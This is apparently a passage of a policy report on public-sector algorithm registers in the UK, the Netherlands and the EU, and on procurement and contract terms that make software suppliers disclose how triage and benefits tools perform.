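The register had about six records in the spring of 2024 and 59 by May 2025, after the government asked each department to list its tools and then write a record for each. The new entries included a system that helps inspectors choose which MOT garages to visit and one that automatically gives some households a discount on their energy bills.

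The number of records had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. Researchers counted 133 that summer. An undated GOV.UK page, *Document type*, gives the number of record pages as 155.

Most of this growth came from the mandate. The register was voluntary for its first two and a half years and received only a handful of records in that time. This is fairly good evidence that merely recommending the standard to hospital trusts will not produce many records.

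The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified. That milestone covered only tools identified by March 2025 and excluded arm's-length bodies such as NHS England. It also depended on departments recognising their own algorithms, which French agencies struggled to do when officials asked them to identify theirs.

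### The Dutch register and those who stayed off it

The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. By summer 2026 it had 1,507 records, about 11 times as many as the UK's, though the Netherlands has roughly a quarter of the UK's population. Municipalities also publish there, and they make many of the decisions about welfare and housing that affect people most.

According to Peljto and colleagues, the Dutch template has four parts, which cover general information, responsible use, how the system works, and details of the record itself. Officials must say whether a system learns from new data. The template has no separate field for training data, so an official can describe the data a system uses every day and omit the data used to train it. A standard that nine European cities developed together requires a separate description of the training data and has an optional field for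 bias.

A large register can still have big gaps. In a 2024 study summarised by Peljto and colleagues, Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5 per cent of the entries included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. Regulators and campaign groups told her the information was of limited use to them.

She also found that registration had a benefit outsiders would not see, because filling in the form made civil servants work out why they were using a system, what law allowed it and how they were managing its risks. Some had apparently not thought about this properly before. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The probation service, for example, used OXREC for years without the privacy assessment the law required. An official who had to enter the date of that assessment on a public form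 might have noticed sooner that it was missing.

Organisations can also register algorithms selectively to make themselves look good. The researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised the first Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for listing mostly uncontroversial uses and leaving out subjects like welfare fraud and predictive policing. Anyone who relied on those registers alone would have been misled about what the cities' algorithms did.

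### The EU database of high-risk systems

Unlike the ATRS, the EU's AI Act creates a legal duty to register high-risk AI systems in a public database. Companies will have to register a system before they sell it, and public bodies will have to register their use of it. The company's entry must include the system's purpose and a brief description of its data and logic. The public body's entry must summarise its assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and privacy.

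The database, like the Act's right to an explanation, will cover systems for benefits decisions and emergency triage but not most medical devices. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public cannot see.

The definition of AI may exclude still more systems. Peljto and colleagues point out that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 list linear and logistic regression among the methods that do not count as AI. OXREC is a regression model, so it might never enter the database. If it did, it would probably go in the closed section because it is used in criminal justice. The ATRS is better designed on this point, because a public body can harm as many people with a simple formula as with a neural network.

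The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Peljto and colleagues, whose audit describes the position in May 2026, treated the database as not yet available.

A company that sells the same benefits or triage system in Britain and the EU will have to describe it in the EU database, where British buyers and reporters will be able to read the description. British hospitals will not have to register anything.

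### Empty fields and missing systems

Das and Guha (2026) made the widest comparison of registers so far in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They collected 8,368 records from 17 inventories covering 72 countries and checked which of 23 kinds of information each inventory had a field for. Every inventory gave the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the American one had a field for how to appeal, and only the American and Dutch ones had a field for risks.

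This result is unfair to the UK, because the ATRS template has fields for both appeals and risks. Das and Guha may have used only the facts in the register's search listing, such as the organisation, date and stage of development, without opening the full records. That would also explain why they found the British entries almost 100 per cent complete. Even with this correction, most governments do not use their registers to tell people how to challenge a decision.

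Adding fields to a register does not ensure that anybody fills them in. The American inventory had fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but on average only 55 per cent of its available fields contained anything, and the field on appeals was often blank. Argentina's had fields for only five kinds, but all of them were completed.

Germany has the same problem on a smaller scale. It has no compulsory national register, so Peljto and colleagues audited two voluntary platforms against a checklist based on a proposal for a compulsory one. The federal government's platform, MaKI, listed 115 active systems in May 2026 and another 205 that were planned, in development or being withdrawn. Its fields for data-protection assessments were empty, without explanation, for every system the team analysed. The other platform, which mainly promotes German AI research and business, published nothing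 about risk. The audit's individual findings are more useful than its totals, because it counts each checklist item equally and a missing logo lowers a platform's result as much as a missing rights assessment.

An empty field can be informative if readers know why it is empty. A reporter who sees no rights assessment listed for a benefits system can ask the agency whether it did one. The British practice of marking a field "EXEMPT" and giving a reason is better than leaving it blank, if departments follow it.

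Systems missing from a register are harder to spot than facts missing from an entry. Das and Guha compared national registers with a separate list that the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch compiles. The method for estimating undiscovered faults from two audits can also estimate how many systems are missing from both lists.

Norway's register had 179 records and the European list had 65 Norwegian ones, with 48 on both. That gives an estimate of 179 × 65 / 48, or about 242 systems in total, so the two lists together probably included most of them. The UK's register had 133 records and the European list had 135 UK ones, with only six on both, which gives an estimate of nearly 3,000 systems.

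The British estimate is almost certainly too high, because the European list includes kinds of project that the UK register does not have to cover, and because Das and Guha counted a match only when the descriptions clearly fitted the same system. Even so, the two lists of about 130 systems share only six, so they cannot both be close to complete.

### Who uses registers, and what people want to know

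Before it wrote the standard, the British government paid for research on what the public wanted. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* reports that participants thought every category of information about an algorithm should be available, preferably on one central website. They assumed that journalists and researchers would study it and raise any concerns, and did not expect to read it all themselves. The template's two tiers came from this research. In the first version, the short tier was a simple explanation of how and why a body uses the tool, with directions for finding out more, according to the UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021).

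BritainThinks found in the same research that people were not very interested in the subject and that publishing the information might raise their understanding and trust slightly.

Registers also only partly meet patients' priorities. Participants in the Health Foundation's 2026 workshops cared most about accuracy and human oversight. A good ATRS record would describe the oversight, but it would include only the accuracy figures that the public body had chosen. For accuracy, the searchable safety information that the National Commission recommended for AI devices might be more helpful.

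The experts on whom the public relies do not always find what they need either. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied another Dutch city's register entry for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who gets welfare benefits. The entry was fairly thorough, covering the data, the laws the program applies, the caseworker's discretion and the complaints procedure.

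The researchers asked eight people from the city's staff, campaign groups and municipal ombudsmen to map how the whole system worked. The group identified dangers that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful refusals and claimants' inability to contest them. Eight people are too few to show how often registers omit such dangers. But the ombudsmen and campaigners knew what happened to claimants after a decision, which a description of the software does not include.

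People also cannot learn from a register whether an algorithm affected their own case. A claimant who does not suspect that a program scored her has no reason to search the register. For this reason, French decision letters must mention the algorithm, and a British public body could link to the ATRS record in its letters at almost no cost.

The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of the register's effect on public understanding and trust as completed in March 2026. It says it analysed the published records, but it gives no results and does not seem to have released a report. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear and complete, but the service would have to ask people who had read them to find out whether they affect trust. It could also count the complaints, news stories and corrections that began with a record to see whether the records help anyone.

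## What procurement rules and contracts can oblige suppliers to disclose

Officials can only enter in a register what the supplier has told the public body, and suppliers are most willing to answer questions before the buyer signs. Suppose a hospital pays £60,000 a year for an online triage tool that would later cost £150,000 to replace, in staff time, retraining and new connections to the records system. Before signing, the hospital can reject the tool at almost no cost. If it asks two years later for test results it forgot to request, the supplier can refuse, or charge £100,000 for them, and the hospital would still lose more by switching.

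### Records that agencies never had

For a study published in 2018, the American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 open-records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs, including ones for policing, bail and child protection. Brauneis reports in *Algorithmic Transparency for Governments* that most governments disclosed too little for anyone to judge whether the programs were accurate or fair. Only Allegheny County supplied both the rules of its child-protection program and a substantial account of how the developers had arrived at them.

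Trade secrecy explained some of the refusals, but many agencies had no records to hand over, because either nobody had written them or the supplier had kept them. Agencies often didn't know what data a program had learned from or which facts about a person it used. As with freedom of information requests in the UK, requests under a records law could obtain only what the agency held.

Brauneis sets three conditions for adequate transparency. Governments must record what they want an algorithm to achieve and how they tested it, contractors must tell the agency how they developed it, and agencies and courts must treat trade secrecy as a limited exception. An agency has to deal with the first two when it buys the program, because a court cannot later order the release of test results that don't exist.

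### What suppliers write on a voluntary form

American local governments have since tried to ask suppliers better questions. The GovAI Coalition, which began in 2023 and now has more than 600 member public bodies, wrote a standard form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions for suppliers on topics such as training data, performance and bias. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

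Two of the researchers scored the 39 sheets from 1 to 3 on several subjects. Suppliers described the purpose of their tools well, and 16 sheets got full marks for this. But 22 sheets got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another that its collection methods were proprietary. Performance results were missing from 21 sheets, 18 of which named a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. None of the reported results came from tests on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

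The suppliers gave several reasons for saying so little:

- They expected anything they wrote to a government to become public under records laws, where a competitor could read it. Small companies without lawyers worried about this most.
- They regarded details such as their prompts and the way they had adjusted a model as their main advantage over competitors.
- Many had built their product on another company's language model and did not know what data that company had used.

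Some also saw the sheet mainly as an advertisement, because the coalition puts completed sheets in a searchable online catalogue. When asked about performance, one supplier reported that its tool cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent, which is useful to a buyer but does not show whether the reports were accurate. Buyers did not always press for more. A city finance specialist reported caring only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition mostly checks whether a sheet is complete.

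This is good evidence that voluntary forms don't produce the facts a careful buyer needs. It is weaker evidence about contracts, because a supplier may tell a hospital in confidence what it wouldn't post online. Confidentiality would help if the supplier fears competitors, but not if it lacks the facts because it built its tool on someone else's model. A buyer can at least make that supplier name the other model and test the finished product.

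Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheets to start a conversation and assessing the system through audits, pilots or other tests. Better wording would also help, because a supplier can easily answer "How does your system perform?" with a slogan. A table with a row for each patient group and a column for missed urgent cases would show an obvious gap if the supplier had no figures.

### What British procurement law makes public

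The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, governs most software purchases by English public bodies, including NHS trusts. Buyers must publish notices when they invite bids and award contracts. For a contract worth more than £5 million, they must normally also publish a copy, set at least three performance measures, and publish the supplier's results against them at least once a year. They can redact trade secrets and other sensitive commercial information only if there is an overriding public interest in withholding it.

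The public can therefore learn a lot about the deal but very little about the product. The Act does not require disclosure of training data, error rates or source code, so a buyer that wants these has to make disclosure a term of the contract. Many algorithms also cost too little to trigger the stronger duties. At DERM's discounted price of £35.90 per referral, a trust would have to buy well over 100,000 assessments before it had to publish the contract.

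The performance measures could be more useful than they might seem, because the buyer chooses them. A hospital with a large enough triage contract could measure the share of urgent patients whom the tool marked as routine, and would then have to publish the result every year. But it could instead choose three measures of how often the website was working, which would not show how well the tool triaged patients.

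Government policy on AI purchases adds few binding requirements. Procurement Policy Note 017, which the Cabinet Office issued for central government in February 2025, gives buyers sample questions about whether bidders used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. Official guidelines from 2020 advise buyers to make explainability a design criterion and to avoid depending on one supplier, but the law does not require departments to follow this advice.

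The NHS clinical safety standard DCB0129 also requires makers of health software to keep a log of the hazards they have identified and write a safety case explaining how they have reduced them. A hospital should read both before it buys the software. The safety case covers only hazards the maker identified, and patients usually can't see either document.

### Terms that other governments use

Canada has some of the clearest terms on proprietary software. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system or statistical model that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision about someone, or to help an official make it. The wording described here dates from April 2023, and a fourth review of the directive followed. If a department uses proprietary software, it must ensure that:

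- it receives and keeps every released version;
- the government can access and test the system when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, with safeguards against leaks;
- the government can authorise outsiders to carry out the review.

Keeping every version is particularly useful because an auditor can then run the one that made a disputed decision, even if the claimant challenges it two years later and the supplier has since replaced the software or gone out of business. The directive mentions "software components" without defining them, so a careful department would also name the model's weights in the contract. If the weights stayed on the supplier's computers, an auditor couldn't rerun the decision with a copy of the program alone.

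Canada has different rules for code that the government owns. Departments must release custom code unless it processes highly classified data or an exemption in the access-to-information law would apply. They can also restrict who may see the released code. The directive therefore follows Goldacre and Morley's distinction between code that the state paid somebody to write and products that a company developed for itself.

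Departments must also have a qualified expert review any system that could have a moderate or greater effect on people, and must publish the review or a plain summary before they start using the system. Alternatively, they can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The expert can be a paid contractor, so the review is not always independent. The directive binds federal departments, but provinces run most Canadian hospitals, so those hospitals can buy a triage tool without following it.

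A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model AI clauses in 2023 and revised them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The fuller of the two versions, for high-risk systems, covers testing, technical documents, record-keeping and audits, and obliges the supplier to help the public body explain individual results to the people affected. Buyers can attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, which must still cover price, liability and most other matters. The clauses are voluntary, so a supplier can refuse them, and a hospital that badly needs the product may agree to drop them.

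In April 2025, the White House budget office instructed American federal agencies, in memo M-25-22, to negotiate rights to their data and to what they pay a supplier to produce, to plan for moving to another supplier, and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A companion memo requires testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring for "high-impact" AI, which includes many systems that affect benefits or healthcare. Agencies need the supplier's cooperation to do these things, so they have a strong reason to require it in the contract.

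A third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to obtain basic documents from suppliers of language models, including a model card, which is a short standard description of a model and its limits. The memo comes from an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI", so it focuses mainly on political neutrality. Under the order, officials should also avoid requiring the disclosure of weights where practicable. An agency could comply fully with the memo and still not learn whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write poor English.

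### The American label for clinical software

For almost two years, American hospitals could rely on a federal rule for much of the information they needed about predictive tools. ONC, the health department's office for health technology, certifies the electronic record systems that hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a certified system that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts included who had paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The information had to be in plain language and accessible from the screen where staff used the tool, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

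In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish these labels, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements. The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 but still abolished the labels. From 28 December developers will no longer have to provide them, and certification will no longer require developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

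ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. ONC also argues in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that cheaper certification will attract more developers and so give hospitals more choice. It expects savings of $1.55 billion, a figure that covers the whole rule and not just the labels (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

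A large majority of commenters opposed the proposal to remove the labels. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that choose software and check its safety, rather than doctors on shift. Those committees could compare the supplier's promises with what the tool later did. The commenters have the better argument, because the number of clinicians who opened a label doesn't show ONC how many committees did. How often a label changed a decision to buy would have been a more useful measure. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's device review, so the FDA will not necessarily require this information instead.

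Nonalgorithmic advises American hospitals to copy the 31 items into their contracts and to require them again with every update. NHS buyers could do the same. Any company that has sold a predictive tool under the American rule has already gathered most of this information, so it would struggle to argue that an English hospital was asking too much.

### The NHS contract with Palantir

The most controversial software contract in the NHS is for the Federated Data Platform. NHS England awarded it to a group led by Palantir in November 2023, and it is worth up to £330 million over up to seven years. The platform combines records that a hospital keeps in separate systems, and staff use applications on it to schedule operations, plan discharges and manage waiting lists.

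Palantir's product is a data platform rather than a single decision algorithm. Even if Palantir published all of the platform's source code, a patient would not learn why somebody else had her operation first. That would depend on the rules of the waiting-list application, if it ranks patients at all, and on what staff did with the list. People who want transparency should therefore ask about each application separately.

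NHS England published the contract in December 2023, but 417 of its 586 pages were blacked out, according to a count by the campaign group Good Law Project. The group threatened legal action and complained that the missing pages included terms on the protection of personal data. Readers could see the parties and the maximum the NHS might spend, but they could not check many of the promises officials had made about the deal. The contract predates the Procurement Act's test for redactions, under which a buyer would struggle to justify hiding terms that reveal nothing about a supplier's prices or methods.

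NHS organisations control the patient records, and Palantir may process them only as those organisations instruct. Palantir owns Foundry, the software the platform runs on. Even if the NHS owns an application's rules, moving them elsewhere can be hard because someone would have to rebuild the application for different software. Each additional task a hospital moves onto the platform raises the cost of leaving.

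By late 2026 the contract had run for three of its possible seven years. Much of the public argument about whether to keep it has concerned Palantir's work for armed forces and immigration authorities, which is a separate matter from whether patients can understand the software. A break point in 2027 gives NHS England back some of the leverage it had before it signed. It could make staying conditional on a public list of every application that ranks or selects patients, with the rules each one uses. Palantir would take that demand seriously only if it believed the NHS could manage without the platform.

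### Clauses for a triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads patients' answers to an online form and marks each request as urgent or routine. The supplier will not publish the model. The hospital could ask for these terms:

| Subject | What the supplier agrees to |
|---|---|
| Test results | Report missed urgent cases and false alarms for the exact version on sale, by age, sex, ethnic group and need for an interpreter, with the number of patients in each group |
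| Updates | Give 30 days' notice, describe what has changed, and keep the old version available in the meantime |
| Audit | Keep every version for six years and let the hospital, or an auditor it chooses, examine it |
| Outcome data | Give the hospital a log of each patient's answers, result and software version, and let it publish what it finds |
| Reasons | Within ten working days of a request, identify the answers that most affected a patient's result |
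| Exit | Hand over the logs in an open format and keep the service running for six months |

The numbers of patients matter because a dangerous tool can look safe in a small group. If a tool makes no mistakes among n patients, the highest error rate that is still reasonably likely is about

3 / n

Suppose the supplier tested the tool on 30 urgent patients who needed an interpreter, and it marked all of them as urgent. It might still miss up to 10 per cent of such patients. The supplier would need to test 300 of them without a miss to show that the rate was below about 1 per cent. Few suppliers will have that many, so the contract should let the hospital switch the tool off for a group of patients until there is enough evidence. Until then, a nurse can read those patients' forms.

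The hospital should also run the tool in the background for a few months while staff keep sorting requests without seeing its results. This shows how the tool performs on local patients before it can harm any of them. Epic's customers could have done the same with its first sepsis model.

Testing an update is more useful than reading a description of the changes. The hospital could keep 1,000 past requests for which doctors have agreed on the right answer, and run the old and new versions on them. If 40 results change, a doctor needs to look at only those 40. This would show in advance whether an update that is better on average, as Transpara's was, makes the results worse for some patients. If the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier could adjust the model to suit the test cases, so the hospital should replace some of them regularly. An urgent safety repair cannot wait 30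 days, so the supplier should be free to install it at once and explain it the next day.

A supplier that uses another company's language model may not control when that model changes. The contract should require the supplier to name the model, stay on a fixed version where it can, and pass on any notice that the model will be withdrawn. If the supplier can't promise even that, the hospital knows its tests could go out of date without warning, so it should probably not let the tool mark anyone as routine without a person checking.

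The audit clause can borrow Canada's wording, but it should also let the hospital audit once a year without giving a reason. Canadian departments get access when a particular audit or investigation needs it, and a supplier might argue that a routine check does not qualify. The auditor can inspect the model's inner workings in confidence. It would be fair for the hospital to pay for the audit unless the auditor finds a serious fault, in which case the supplier would pay.

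Some software licences take away the customer's right to publish findings about the product. Since the 1980s, some database companies have barred customers from publishing performance tests without permission. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose test results Oracle had objected to. A hospital that accepted such a clause could discover that a triage tool was missing heart attacks and need the supplier's consent to tell other hospitals.

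The log will record only what the tool decided. To count the tool's mistakes, the hospital has to link the log to later records, such as emergency admissions within a week of a routine result. Suppliers also want this information to improve their models, so the hospital can bargain with it. NICE's price for DERM already includes a discount for buyers who share biopsy results.

The clause on giving patients reasons needs careful wording, because a supplier could satisfy a vague one with a paragraph about its "advanced clinical AI". The hospital should require the supplier to rerun the real model with one answer changed at a time. A patient could then learn that her request would have been marked urgent if she had not ticked "pain has improved". If she ticked that box by mistake, she would know what to correct. The clause must also let the hospital pass the explanation on to her without asking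 the supplier again.

These terms have little effect unless the supplier faces consequences for ignoring them. If the hospital can withhold only 10 per cent of a £60,000 yearly fee, or £6,000, a supplier that would have to spend £20,000 on better tests would save money by breaking the contract. A right to stop using the tool and stop paying is a stronger threat, but it is credible only if the hospital has enough trained staff to sort requests by hand for a few weeks. Having those staff would also help if the software failed.

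### When the buyer is small

A supplier might accept these terms from NHS England but refuse them from a GP practice. If a practice pays £4,000 a year for its triage software, the supplier would lose very little by turning it away, and a £60,000 audit would cost the practice as much as 15 years of fees. If 300 such practices shared the audit, each would pay £200, and their combined fees would be worth £1.2 million a year to the supplier.

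Buyers gain bargaining power when they agree to reject a supplier together, or when one body buys for all of them. Sharing a form is not enough. Members of the GovAI Coalition agreed on the questions, but each still buys its own software, so a supplier that leaves the training-data box almost empty can sell to a city that accepts this.

Joint purchasing can also make a contract subject to British transparency law. A single five-year contract for those 300 practices would be worth £6 million, which is above the threshold at which the buyer must normally publish the contract and set performance measures. But the duty to set and publish performance measures would not apply under a framework agreement, in which a central body agrees the terms and each practice then signs its own small contract.

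In 2023 NHS England put £21 million into AI software for reading chest scans, which 66 hospital trusts bought jointly through 12 regional imaging networks. Angus Ramsay and colleagues at University College London reported in 2025 that contracting had taken four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the trusts were still not using the tools with patients. Busy clinical staff, old and varied computer systems, and scepticism about AI also contributed to the delay. But joint purchasing does not make a purchase quick, and a trust short of radiologists might reasonably prefer a weaker contract now.

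Buying together also spreads any fault more widely. If every practice in a region uses the same triage tool, an update that causes it to misclassify chest pain reaches all their patients on the same day. A central body could reduce this risk by approving several suppliers on the same disclosure terms and letting each hospital or practice choose between them. It could negotiate and pay for the audit once, while the hospitals tested the tool on their own patients, since a central test would not have shown Michigan's doctors how badly Epic's model worked in their wards.

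Demanding terms can drive out small suppliers too. A large company can assign a lawyer and a statistician to a contract like the one above, but a company of ten people may decide not to bid. Buyers can reduce this risk by matching the terms to the software's use. Software that drafts appointment letters for staff to check does not need six years of stored versions. A small supplier that cannot afford to test a triage tool for missed emergencies could ask the NHS to share the cost of a trial, as Swedish public funders and charities did for breast screening. The supplier should not be able to sell the tool without a trial.
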